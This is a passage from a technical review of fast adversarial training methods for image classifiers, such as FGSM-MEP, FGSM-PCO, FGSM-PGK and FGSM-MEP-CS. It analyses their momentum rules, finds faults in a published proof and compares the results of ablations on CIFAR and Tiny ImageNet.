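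A later group retrained FGSM-MEP and got similar results. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* reports best-checkpoint AutoAttack accuracies of 25.65% on CIFAR-100 and 17.00% on Tiny ImageNet. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FGSM-MEP reached 38.38% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 33.52% for N-FGSM and 25.34% for FGSM-RS.

FGSM-MEP can still collapse, as it did at epoch 50 on Tiny ImageNet in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's plot of collapses on this dataset comes from runs with a cyclic learning rate, whereas Jia and colleagues lowered theirs in steps. This difference may explain why only Wang's group saw a collapse.

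Wang and colleagues object that FGSM-MEP has no way to recover once its attack starts to fail. Their alternative, FGSM-PCO, also starts from the previous epoch's adversarial example. It trains on a mixture of that example and a new one that lies a double-length step further on:

x_train = λ x_old + (1 − λ)(x_old + 2ε s)

The weight λ is the model's confidence in the correct class after an ordinary step. Multiplying out the brackets gives x_old + 2ε(1 − λ)s, so before clipping, the mixture is FGSM-EP with a variable step. The step is 8/255 at 50% confidence but only 1.6/255 at 90%, where the model trains on an example close to the old one. When Wang and colleagues switched the collapsed FGSM-MEP run to FGSM-PCO, the model regained its robustness.

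### What the momentum does at μ = 0.3

In FGSM-MEP's printed equations, the accumulated momentum has almost no influence on the starting perturbation. Later papers still describe the start as the product of that momentum, including *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* in 2026.

The reason is that the rule adds up signs. Every term in the sum is +1 or −1 before it decays, so the part carried over from earlier epochs can be no larger than

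μ + μ² + μ³ + … = μ/(1 − μ)

At μ = 0.3 this is 0.43. The new sign is always 1 or −1, so the total would keep that sign even if every earlier epoch had the opposite one. Therefore sign(mₑ₊₁) equals s, the fourth equation becomes the third, and the stored start is the perturbation the model has just trained on, which makes the method the same as FGSM-EP.

The trace below follows one pixel, with a limit and step size of 8 and an initial noise value of 2. It assumes the gradient has the same sign whichever start the attack uses.

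| Epoch | Sign of gradient | Momentum, μ = 0.3 | Trained perturbation | Momentum, μ = 0.9 | Trained perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 2 | + | 1.30 | 8 | 1.90 | 8 |
| 3 | + | 1.39 | 8 | 2.71 | 8 |
| 4 | − | −0.58 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 5 | − | −1.17 | −8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | + | 0.65 | 0 | 1.27 | 8 |

At μ = 0.3, the momentum changes sign as soon as the gradient does, and the trained perturbations are exactly those of FGSM-EP. At μ = 0.9, the three positive signs outweigh the two negative ones, so the start stays at 8. This delays the response in epoch 5, where FGSM-EP already trains on the harmful value of −8, but it helps in epoch 6, when the gradient turns positive again and the start is still at 8.

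Cropping and flipping the images doesn't change the conclusion, because moving stored values between pixels can't make any of them larger. The one exception is a pixel whose new gradient is exactly zero, where the start moves another step in the old direction. Exact zeros should be rare, since they mostly occur when the model is so confident that its loss rounds to zero. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* found the losses of FGSM-MEP's training examples concentrated between 1.5 and 3.0 throughout training.

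### The sweep over μ and the gap to FGSM-EP

If the experiments followed the printed rule, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-EP should differ only by chance. Jia and colleagues report a difference every time, and always in favour of FGSM-MEP:

| Setting | FGSM-EP, best / last | FGSM-MEP, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 43.39% / 42.84% | 43.99% / 43.26% |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 47.94% / 46.83% | 49.00% / 49.00% |
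| CIFAR-100, with penalty | 24.39% / 24.39% | 25.67% / 25.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, with penalty | 15.36% / 14.93% | 17.56% / 15.50% |

(FGSM-EP's best figure on Tiny ImageNet may be a copy of FGSM-BP's, so only the last checkpoints are safe to compare there.)

If two algorithms were identical, the chance of the same one winning all four comparisons would be one in eight. The size of the gaps also matters. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the standard deviation for FGSM-PGI across three seeds was only 0.08 points. Weight averaging probably reduced the variation between those runs, but chance would still be unlikely to produce a gap of more than a point on both CIFAR datasets.

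The search for the best μ may account for some of the gap on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, and robust accuracy under PGD-50, AutoAttack and a third attack was highest at 0.3 in each case. At that value, the old signs can't outweigh a new one, because that requires μ/(1 − μ) to exceed 1, which means μ above 0.5. At 0.6, it takes three agreeing signs in a row to outweigh the next. At 1.0, every past epoch counts equally, so the momentum becomes a majority vote.

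The five settings of μ from 0.1 to 0.5 are therefore the same algorithm under the printed rule, and any difference between them is run-to-run variation. The best of five such runs should score about 1.2 standard deviations above their average, an advantage that a single run of FGSM-EP doesn't have. If the runs did follow the printed rule, the sweep would also be evidence against momentum, since none of the settings where momentum has an effect did as well as 0.3. But the choice of μ on CIFAR-10 can't explain the gap on CIFAR-100.

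The more likely explanation is that the experiments used a rule different from the printed one. One candidate is a sum of gradients instead of signs. MI-FGSM, an older multi-step attack, uses momentum in this way. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, gives its update as

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The division scales each gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, but differences in size between pixels remain. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient was 10 on the last visit and is −2 now, in some small unit. At μ = 0.3 the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, which has the old gradient's sign. If each gradient were replaced by its sign, the sum would be 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which has the new gradient's sign. When the full values are used, the old gradient sets the direction whenever it has the opposite sign to the new one and is more than 3.3 times as large, which could easily happen at many pixels.

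Resets are another candidate. Wang and colleagues say that FGSM-MEP periodically resets its momentum during training, but neither the equations nor the step-by-step procedure in the supplement includes a reset. Clearing only the momentum would make no difference under the printed rule, but also clearing the stored starts, as ATTA does, would change the training examples. Jia and colleagues have released their code, but whether it contains unsigned gradients or resets is unconfirmed.

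Wang and colleagues also suspect that accumulated momentum lowers clean accuracy by moving the adversarial examples further from the clean images. The ablation offers little support for this. With the penalty, FGSM-MEP's clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was a point lower than FGSM-EP's, but without the penalty it was 0.4 points higher.

### Weighting the momentum by attack success

In their 2023 follow-up, Jia and colleagues argue that FGSM-MEP also accumulates gradients from failed attacks, which limits its robustness. Their revised method, FGSM-WMEP, multiplies each new sign by a measure of how well the attack works:

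Γ = 1 − (accuracy on attacked images) / (accuracy on clean images)

mₑ₊₁ = μ mₑ + Γ s

The accuracies presumably cover a whole batch, because for a single misclassified image the formula would divide by zero.

With this change, momentum can affect the starting perturbation even when signs are used. Suppose the model classifies 80% of clean images and 48% of attacked images correctly, so that Γ is 0.4. For a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign, the momentum builds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.3) = 0.57, of which 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.17 carries into the next epoch. While Γ stays near 0.4, a gradient of the opposite sign still reverses the momentum's sign. If Γ falls below 0.17, which happens when accuracy on attacked images rises above 66% with clean accuracy still at 80%, the momentum keeps its old sign and the start stays where it was.

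Such a rise usually comes with catastrophic overfitting. The printed version of FGSM-WMEP therefore relies on momentum when the new gradients have become unreliable, and in normal training it still uses the FGSM-EP start. Jia and colleagues show in a chart that FGSM-WMEP is the most robust of their initialisation methods under every attack they tried. The printed rules would explain this advantage only if the attack's success rate fell sharply at some point in the run.

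### Proposition 1 and its proof

The length bound mentioned in the discussion of FGSM-BP is Proposition 1 in Jia and colleagues' paper, and it covers all their carried starts. If the finished perturbation δ stays within a Euclidean distance ε of its start and the step α is at most ε, then

E‖δ‖ ≤ ε/√d

where d is the number of coordinates. Since a single pixel at the limit is enough to exceed this bound, something must be wrong in the derivation. The proof in the supplement has three faults, and the first is that it doesn't use the carried start at all.

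The argument treats each coordinate of the start as uniform noise between −ε and ε. This describes a random start, but most values in a carried start are −ε, 0 or ε when the step is ε. Since the argument uses no property of a carried start, it would give FGSM-RS the same bound under the same assumptions.

Next, the proof caps the square of every coordinate of the perturbation at ε²/d. On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, each pixel value could then change by at most 0.14/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The proposition's assumption doesn't imply this cap. A perturbation can stay within ε of its start and still differ from it in only one pixel value, and the start may be far from zero. The algorithm only clips each pixel value's change to ε, which is about 55 times the proof's cap.

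The last fault is in the arithmetic. Adding up d coordinates gives

E‖δ‖² ≤ d · E[ min( ε²/d, (η + αs)² ) ] ≤ d · ε²/d = ε²

where η and s now stand for one coordinate of the start and the sign of its gradient. The proof correctly shows that each expectation is at most ε²/d, but its conclusion leaves out the factor of d in front. Even with the cap, the argument gives a bound of ε instead of ε/√d.

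Jia and colleagues compare their bound with √(d/3)·ε for FGSM-RS, citing Andriushchenko and Flammarion. That value, about 32ε on CIFAR-10, is the length of the random noise before the attack takes its step. The length formula for FGSM-RS gives this value when α = 0. At the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, it gives about 49ε.

Under the staleness model from the last section, perturbations from carried starts are about as long as those from unrelated starts. With a step of ε, the typical length is 50ε if 77% of gradient signs persist between visits, compared with 45ε for an unrelated start. Persistent signs make the perturbation longer, which is the opposite of what the proposition suggests.

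Even a correct bound would not show the faster convergence that Jia and colleagues infer from it. In optimisation, a short perturbation doesn't indicate a nearby optimum the way a small gradient does. On the two-pixel surface, the best perturbation, (8, −8), is as long as the limit allows. The 2023 follow-up extends the proposition to FGSM-WMEP with the same bound. The case for carried starts therefore depends on the experiments.

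### Batch momentum

FGSM-MEP's storage grows with the dataset. *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* and its extended version, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, avoid this by applying momentum across batches. The method, called batch momentum initialization, averages finished perturbations instead of gradients:

δₖ = clip( ηₖ₋₁ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + ηₖ₋₁, y)), −ε, ε )

ηₖ = ρ ηₖ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) δₖ

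Here k counts batches, and the first batch starts from uniform noise. The model trains on δₖ, and the next batch starts from the running average ηₖ. As in FGSM-BP, the start comes from other images. The recommended ρ is 0.75, so the newest perturbation makes up a quarter of the next start. The paper describes the results as insensitive to ρ.

The method stores only one batch of starts, which takes about 1.6 megabytes for 128 CIFAR-10 images. FGSM-MEP's two arrays take nearly 800 times as much.

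Averaging weakens the influence of any one image's perturbation. The next trace compares FGSM-BP and batch momentum at one pixel. The limit and step size are 8, and both methods start from noise of 4.

| Batch | Sign of gradient | FGSM-BP: start, trained | Batch momentum: start, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| 2 | − | 8, 0 | 5, −3 |
| 3 | − | 0, −8 | 3, −5 |
| 4 | + | −8, 0 | 1, 8 |

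FGSM-BP twice starts at the limit in the wrong direction, so the whole step only cancels the old value. With batch momentum, the start is closer to zero, so part of each step moves the pixel in the harmful direction. The trained values also vary more, which fits the paper's aim of making the examples more diverse.

If the start is unrelated to the new gradient, half of the pixels start in the right direction and end at ε, and the other half end short of ε by the size of their start. The average push is therefore ε minus half the average size of the start. With ε = 8, this is 5.3 for FGSM-BP and 6.0 for uniform noise. For batch momentum, iterating the update with random signs gives roughly 6.5. A larger ρ would shrink the start further and strengthen the push, but it would also bring the method closer to plain FGSM from a zero start, which collapses.

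The ablation in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reports only clean accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy. Besides batch momentum, the full method gradually softens the training labels, adds a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, and gives less weight to the loss on images the model already classifies correctly.

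| Components | Clean accuracy, best / last | PGD-10 accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.29% / 91.33% | 41.70% / 14.60% |
| Batch momentum | 82.50% / 82.91% | 53.82% / 53.70% |
| Batch momentum, softer labels | 86.73% / 89.04% | 47.66% / 45.17% |
| Batch momentum, penalty | 83.83% / 84.10% | 51.00% / 50.55% |
| Batch momentum, softer labels, penalty | 82.25% / 82.25% | 56.85% / 56.85% |
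| All four | 83.19% / 83.21% | 57.63% / 57.31% |

Batch momentum alone prevents the collapse in the first row and adds 12 points at the best checkpoint. Adding only softer labels or only the penalty lowers robustness, but adding both raises it.

The second row's 53.82% is surprisingly good. It matches the 53.76% that Jia and colleagues report for PGD training, although the second row uses one gradient step and no penalty. In their experiments, FGSM-BP without a penalty reached only 45.77% under the somewhat stronger PGD-50. The modest increase in push in the simple model seems too small to explain the difference. The ablation includes neither FGSM-BP nor a random start with the same step, so it doesn't show how much of the result comes from the averaging. AutoAttack results for the second row would also help, because the full method's lead over FGSM-MEP shrinks under that attack. On Tiny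 ImageNet, the lead is 2.0 points under PGD-50 but only 0.2 under AutoAttack (17.20% against 17.00%).

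## Penalties and averaging added to carried starts

The best results for FGSM-BP, FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP all come from runs that add a consistency penalty to the training loss. Later methods keep a carried start and add weight averaging, a limit on how fast the loss may change, or a mixture of old and new adversarial examples. Each addition also helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, so the improvement is not due to the start alone.

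### The consistency penalty

In the weight update, Jia and colleagues minimise

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x + η) ‖²

Here f gives the network's outputs, one number per class; η is the starting perturbation, and δ is the perturbation after the attack step. The first term is the usual loss on the adversarial example. The second is the squared distance between the outputs before and after the attack step, with weight λ = 10.

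Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the network's outputs are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) at the start and (1.6, 1.3, 0.5) after the step. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so a weight of 10 gives a penalty of 2.5, while the cross-entropy loss on the finished example is 0.73. Even a moderate change in the outputs can therefore dominate the loss, which strongly pushes training towards a network that is flatter along the direction of the attack. This flatness also makes the one-step attack more reliable.

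The penalty raises training time on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes. Without it, each batch needs two pairs of forward and backward passes, one for the attack at x + η and one for the weight update at x + δ. The penalty depends on the outputs at both points, so the weight update also needs a backward pass from the outputs at x + η. The attack's backward pass can't be reused because it started from the loss and ran before the perturbation was finished. If the update also repeats the forward pass, each batch needs three pairs instead of two, a ratio of 1.5. The measured time ratio is 1.43. Random-start training also goes from 51 to 73 minutes with the penalty, so the carried start accounts for none of the increase.

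GAT and NuAT, which penalize differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, took 114 and 104 minutes in the same experiments. Both use their penalties to make the adversarial examples as well as to update the weights, whereas Jia and colleagues use theirs only in the weight update.

The penalty has less to act on when the attack step moves the image less. With a step of ε from uniform noise, the average squared movement per pixel is (2/3)ε². For a carried start, the staleness model from the discussion of FGSM-EP gives 2qε²/(1 + q), where q is the chance that a pixel's gradient has changed sign since the last visit. An unrelated start has q = ½, which also gives (2/3)ε². The average falls to 0.37ε² if 77% of signs persist and to 0.06ε² if 97% persist, because most pixels are already at the limit and stay there. With a very good carried start, the penalty would therefore compare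 two nearly identical images.

### Separating the start from the penalty

Jia and colleagues trained each start with and without the penalty. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint.

| Start | Without penalty | With penalty | Gain from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (FGSM-RS) | 37.07% | 46.80% | 9.73 |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 47.47% | 4.17 |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 47.94% | 4.55 |
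| Momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.99% | 49.00% | 5.01 |

Going from plain FGSM-RS to the full FGSM-MEP adds 11.93 points. If the carried start is added first, it contributes 6.92 points and the penalty contributes 5.01. If the penalty is added first, it contributes 9.73 and the carried start only 2.20. Each therefore contributes about 4.7 points more when it is added first.

Most of this overlap arises because carried starts and the penalty both prevent collapse, so combining them doesn't add that benefit twice. Without the penalty, all three carried starts kept their robustness to the last epoch, ending between 42.08% and 43.26%. The penalty also prevented collapse with a random start, where the best and last checkpoints were the same.

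The 37.07% in the first row is also an unusually low baseline. Jia and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and adversarially trained models usually gain several points of robustness right after the first cut. FGSM-RS collapsed between epochs 70 and 74, so its best checkpoint came before either cut, while the runs with carried starts went through both. In the shorter run, where FGSM-RS did not collapse, it reached 42.92%. GradAlign, which prevents collapse without a carried start, reached 43.45% under the same 110-epoch schedule as the carried starts. Both scores are within about a point of the carried starts without the penalty, so most of the carried starts' apparent gain of 6 to 7 points seems to come from avoiding collapse until the learning rate is cut.

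The column with the penalty better shows the effect of the start, because none of its runs collapsed. In that column, the carried starts add 0.67, 1.14 and 2.20 points over the random start. At the last checkpoint, the lead shrinks to 0.03 points for FGSM-EP and 0.37 for FGSM-BP, but stays at 2.20 for FGSM-MEP. FGSM-MEP's clean accuracy is 81.72%, against 84.41% for the random start with the penalty, so part of its lead may come from the usual trade of clean accuracy for robustness.

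The penalty has a similar cost. It lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points for FGSM-BP, 3.2 for FGSM-EP and 4.6 for FGSM-MEP.

For the three carried starts, the penalty adds 7.3 to 7.5 points under PGD-50 but only 4.2 to 5.0 under AutoAttack, which roughly doubles the gap between the two attacks. Besides making the model harder to fool, the penalty may make the cross-entropy gradient, which PGD-50 follows, less useful to the attacker.

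NuAT's results are another reason to be cautious about crediting the starting perturbation. With ordinary noise and a different penalty, NuAT reached 49.09% on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint, about the same as FGSM-MEP's 49.00%. On CIFAR-100, however, it reached only 11.32%, compared with 25.67% for FGSM-MEP.

### FGSM-PGK: averaging the weights

FGSM-PGK, from the 2023 follow-up by Jia and colleagues, combines the FGSM-WMEP start and the consistency penalty with weight averaging. Ordinary weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and updates it after every training step:

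θ̄ ← κ θ̄ + (1 − κ) θ

With κ = 0.999, each new set of weights contributes a thousandth of the updated average. Averaging adds almost no computation, and evaluating the averaged weights θ̄ instead of the current weights θ usually gives a more robust model.

When the current weights collapse, the averaged weights eventually collapse too. With 391 updates per epoch on CIFAR-10, weights from before the collapse make up 68% of the average one epoch later, but only 2% after ten epochs. When Jia and colleagues added ordinary averaging to FGSM-RS, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 37.07% to 45.15% at the best checkpoint but stayed at zero at the last.

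As a remedy, they slow the averaging when the training attack stops working. They measure the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean images, Λ, which FGSM-WMEP also uses. They keep κ at its normal value while Λ is below a threshold ν and replace it with κΛ/ν when Λ is above ν.

The printed rule needs a cap on κ that neither the equation nor the algorithm contains. Suppose the threshold ν is 0.80 and Λ rises to 0.95. Then the new κ is 0.999 × 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, so the current weights get a coefficient of −0.19, and the average would move 19% further from them at every update. Capping κ at 1 would fix this by freezing the average. But since κ starts at 0.999, it reaches 1 when Λ is only 0.1% above the threshold, so the capped rule would stop the averaging almost as soon as Λ passes the threshold.

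FGSM-RS with the adaptive rule had an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.63% at the best checkpoint and 46.57% at the last, and its clean accuracy hardly changed either, as expected if the average had stopped updating. The network still collapses during training, but the rule preserves an average from before the collapse, as early stopping would, without needing a separate attack on held-out images.

The next table puts the random-start runs beside the ablation of FGSM-PGK. All figures are for the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10.

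| Start | Additions | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary averaging | 78.75% | 45.15% |
| Random | Adaptive averaging | 79.44% | 46.63% |
| FGSM-WMEP | None | 84.92% | 44.92% |
| FGSM-WMEP | Adaptive averaging | 84.07% | 46.08% |
| FGSM-WMEP | Penalty | 81.77% | 49.02% |
| FGSM-WMEP | Penalty and adaptive averaging | 81.58% | 49.51% |

With averaging but no penalty, the random start is slightly more robust than the carried one, but its clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower. Some of that gap probably comes from the learning rate again, since the random-start average would have stopped changing before the cuts at epochs 100 and 105.

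Averaging adds 1.2 points of robustness without the penalty and 0.5 with it. The weighted momentum adds even less in the full method. FGSM-WMEP beats FGSM-MEP by 0.9 points when neither has the penalty, but with the penalty FGSM-WMEP scores 49.02% and FGSM-MEP scores 49.00%.

The gains are larger on harder tasks. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGK reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.28%, compared with 50.11% for FGSM-MEP and 51.67% for PGD training. FGSM-PGK took 8.3 hours, the same as FGSM-MEP, while PGD took 31.9 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGK fell from 18.33% at the best checkpoint to 17.86% at the last, while FGSM-MEP fell from 17.56% to 15.50%. So averaging also reduced the gradual loss of robustness late in training.

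In the 30-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate, FGSM-PGK scored 46.79% and FGSM-MEP 46.65%. A learning rate that falls gradually already reduces the noise in the final weights, so averaging may have little left to remove.

The comparison with PGD training gives FGSM-PGK an advantage, because the PGD baseline uses early stopping but no averaging. Jia and colleagues cite work in which averaging makes multi-step training more robust, so adding the same averaging to PGD might eliminate FGSM-PGK's 1.6-point lead on the Wide ResNet.

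### FGSM-MEP-CS: limiting jumps in the loss

Carried starts and the consistency penalty are not enough to prevent collapse at larger perturbation limits. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained three CIFAR-10 models with each of FGSM-RS, GradAlign and FGSM-MEP at 16/255, and all nine collapsed. The FGSM-MEP models collapsed between epochs 10 and 15, earlier than the GradAlign models, which lasted until epochs 40 to 65.

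In these runs, the loss on adversarial examples dropped sharply at the collapse, while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. Some models later recovered without intervention. When they did, both losses rose sharply, clean accuracy fell and robustness returned. All three FGSM-MEP runs recovered in this way and then collapsed again.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that a run whose loss changes smoothly should be stable, and they add a term that limits how far the loss can move between epochs. The method is called ConvergeSmooth, and with FGSM-MEP it becomes FGSM-MEP-CS. The version that performed best works on whole batches:

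1. Record the average clean loss u and the average adversarial loss u′ over the previous epoch.
2. Compute the same two averages, u_B and u′_B, for the current batch.
3. If u_B differs from u by more than a threshold γ, add w₁|u′_B − u′| + w₂|u_B − u| to the training loss.
4. Otherwise, train as usual.

The threshold follows the change in clean loss between the two previous epochs, within fixed bounds, which are 0.02 and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

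With the default weights, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, only the clean loss enters the added term. If its average in the last epoch was 0.80 and γ is 0.03, batches with clean losses of 0.90 and 0.70 each add 0.10 to the training loss. The optimiser reduces the added term by lowering the clean loss in the first case and raising it in the second. A batch with a clean loss of 0.81 adds nothing because it is within γ of the average.

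The added term is meant to raise the clean loss. Clean accuracy often jumps when a single-step run collapses, as it did in Pan's runs, and the term counteracts such a jump, though the rule never tests whether the attack still works.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, averaged over three runs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the last-checkpoint figures in *Supplementary Material for “Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence”*.

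| Method | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50.12% | 14.84% | 0.00% | 67 |
| FGSM-RS with the loss limit | 65.42% | 19.43% | 18.77% | 75 |
| FGSM-MEP | 53.32% | 18.98% | 0.06% | 92 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 63.84% | 23.68% | 22.55% | 101 |
| PGD training | 65.30% | 26.29% | 25.92% | 370 |

The loss limit prevents collapse with both starts and adds only 8 or 9 minutes. FGSM-MEP-CS scores 4.3 points higher than the random-start version, but this gap reflects both the start and the consistency penalty, which FGSM-MEP-CS appears to retain. PGD training is still 2.6 points ahead at the best checkpoint.

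The limit raises FGSM-MEP's best AutoAttack accuracy from 27.23% to 33.26% at 12/255 and from 32.52% to 39.20% at 10/255. At 8/255, accuracy rises only from 49.00% to 49.34%, because FGSM-MEP didn't collapse there. With a random start at 8/255, the limit gives 44.13%, which is as good as any of Jia and colleagues' original carried starts without the penalty. This is further evidence that those starts help mainly by preventing collapse.

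Clean accuracy can fall. At 10/255, it dropped from FGSM-MEP's 83.43% to 75.96% at the best checkpoints. But FGSM-MEP was also much less robust, so some of that loss is necessary for a model to resist attacks at all.

The threshold needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, all three runs were stable with γ at 0.03, two were stable at 0.045, and none were stable at 0.06, where average AutoAttack accuracy was 0.39%. A very small threshold holds the loss nearly constant and prevents the model from learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting at 0.03, raising the threshold if training is stable, and otherwise increasing w₁ in steps until it becomes stable. Tiny ImageNet needed w₁ = 0.5. Each adjustment can require another training run, and the times in the table don't include those runs.

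Zhao and colleagues also used the limit with FGSM-BP on datasets too large for per-image storage. On Tiny ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 16/255, the limit raised AutoAttack accuracy from 3.62% to 5.95%, close to the 6.41% of PGD training. On ImageNet, with the same perturbation size, clean accuracy rose from 13.04% to 26.18%, but AutoAttack accuracy reached only 0.59%, so the model had essentially no robustness.

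They also tried a simpler addition, weight centralization, which penalises the distance between the current weights and the average of the weights from earlier epochs. Unlike FGSM-PGK's averaging, this penalty changes the training run itself. With random starts it reached 17.14% at 16/255, less than the loss limit did, and it did not work together with FGSM-MEP's consistency penalty.

Zhao and colleagues object to the consistency penalty more generally, arguing that the outputs at the starting perturbation are not the best reference for keeping training stable. Their experiments don't test this directly, since they never change the reference point while keeping the rest of the penalty the same.

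### FGSM-PCO: mixing old and new adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues argue that FGSM-MEP's accumulated momentum may lower clean accuracy and that the method can't repair a collapse once one has begun. They propose FGSM-PCO to address both problems.

The method trains on an example, x_train, that lies a variable step away from the image's last adversarial example, x_old. Let x_new be the result of an ordinary step of ε from x_old, and let p be the model's confidence in the correct class at x_new. After a collapse, the model becomes very confident on the new examples, so p approaches 1 and the method trains almost entirely on the old ones, which should still be harmful if they date from before the collapse.

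The old examples don't last long, however. The method replaces x_old with x_new at every visit, so one epoch after a collapse the store contains only examples that the failed attack has changed. Repair therefore has to begin within about an epoch. Collapse itself took only a fifth of an epoch in Pan's runs, which means that most of the stored examples would still predate it when the repair starts. (The printed procedure never clips x_new. Without clipping, a pixel with a steady gradient would move another 8/255 every epoch, so the training code presumably clips it.)

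FGSM-PCO has its own version of the consistency penalty:

β ( ‖f(x_new) − f(x_old)‖² − ‖f(x_train) − f(x_new)‖² ), with β = 10

The first part is the penalty from FGSM-PGI. The minus sign before the second part is surprising, because Wang and colleagues want similar outputs at all three points, yet subtracting a distance rewards the model for increasing it. If the outputs change in a straight line along the attack step, the sum is harmless. Let g be the change in outputs from x_old to x_new. The training example is 2(1 − p) steps from x_old, so its outputs differ from those at x_new by (1 − 2p)g, and the penalty becomes

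β ‖g‖² [ 1 − (1 − 2p)² ] = 4p(1 − p) β ‖g‖²

This is never negative. Its weight falls from the full 10 at 50% confidence to 3.6 at 90% and 0 at 100%. On a curved surface the second part can exceed the first, and the penalty would then encourage inconsistent outputs.

Because the penalty shrinks as confidence rises, recovery from a complete collapse has to come mainly from adversarial examples made before it. Wang and colleagues restored robustness to the collapsed FGSM-MEP run on Tiny ImageNet and to a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 that had collapsed at epoch 16. Plain FGSM keeps no adversarial examples, so unless they had saved some separately, the CIFAR-10 recovery must have started without any from before the collapse. The method can apparently restore robustness in another way too, perhaps through the noise it uses for its first start.

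Zhao and colleagues' FGSM-MEP runs at 16/255 recovered from collapse by themselves, so the claim that other methods can only get worse after a collapse is too strong. But those recoveries were temporary, and waiting for one would be a poor training strategy.

The best evidence for FGSM-PCO comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 ten times with each method at 8/255 and counted how often training collapsed.

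| Method | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 10 of 10 |
| FGSM-RS | 10 of 10 |
| GradAlign | 9 of 10 |
| FGSM-MEP | 6 of 10 |
| FGSM-PCO | 0 of 10 |

If FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO were equally prone to collapse, a split as uneven as six failures to none would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. FGSM-PCO's ten successes are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 25%. The six FGSM-MEP failures matter just as much, because they happened at the standard limit with both the carried start and the consistency penalty in place.

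FGSM-EP also did worse in Wang and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.66% at the best checkpoint to 25.16% at the last, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 65.04% to 73.83%. Jia and colleagues had reported 46.83% at the last checkpoint. FGSM-MEP stayed at 48.23% in the same comparison, so the two methods may differ more in code than in their published equations, or FGSM-EP may vary a lot from run to run.

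On that task, FGSM-PCO was 1.2 points more accurate than FGSM-MEP under PGD-10 (56.32% to 55.13%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (48.04% to 48.23%). PGD training had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the three, at 48.77%. Clean accuracy was 82.05% for FGSM-PCO and 81.72% for FGSM-MEP. This 0.33-point difference only weakly supports the objection that momentum harms clean accuracy, especially since the two methods also differ in their penalties and step lengths.

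The advantage is clearer on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet with a cyclic learning rate, FGSM-PCO ended with 14.55% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 3.09% for FGSM-MEP. FGSM-PCO still lost 3.6 points between its best and last checkpoints. With the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, FGSM-PCO reached 29.80% under PGD-10 in 421 minutes, while PGD training reached 32.36% in 1,397 minutes.

FGSM-PCO takes 60 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 57 for FGSM-MEP, but it uses two thirds of the memory because it stores one adversarial example per image and no momentum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor basis for the mixture when there are very many classes. A model that spreads its probability over thousands of labels may have low confidence even when its prediction is correct, and the method would then take nearly the full double-length step.

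Neither Wang's group nor Zhao's ran an experiment that keeps these additions fixed and changes only the start. Pan and Yao reimplemented FGSM-PCO, FGSM-MEP-CS and the random-start version of the loss limit in their 2026 benchmark, which at least removes code differences from the comparison.

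## One perturbation shared by many images: FGSM-UAP

*Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) introduces FGSM-UAP, which starts many training images from the same perturbation. On CIFAR-10 it stores between 1 and 50 perturbations, while FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP store one for each of the 50,000 training images. Those two methods assume that an image's own history makes the best start, but Pan, Li and Yao argue that random crops and flips already stop a stored perturbation from being specific to its image.

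### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single change that raises the loss on many different images. An ordinary attack looks for the best δ for each image, while a universal attack looks for the one δ that does best on average:

ordinary: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

universal: max over δ in S of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The universal value can't be higher, because an attacker who chooses separately for each image is free to choose the same δ every time.

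Suppose three two-pixel images have the straight-line losses below, with a limit of 8.

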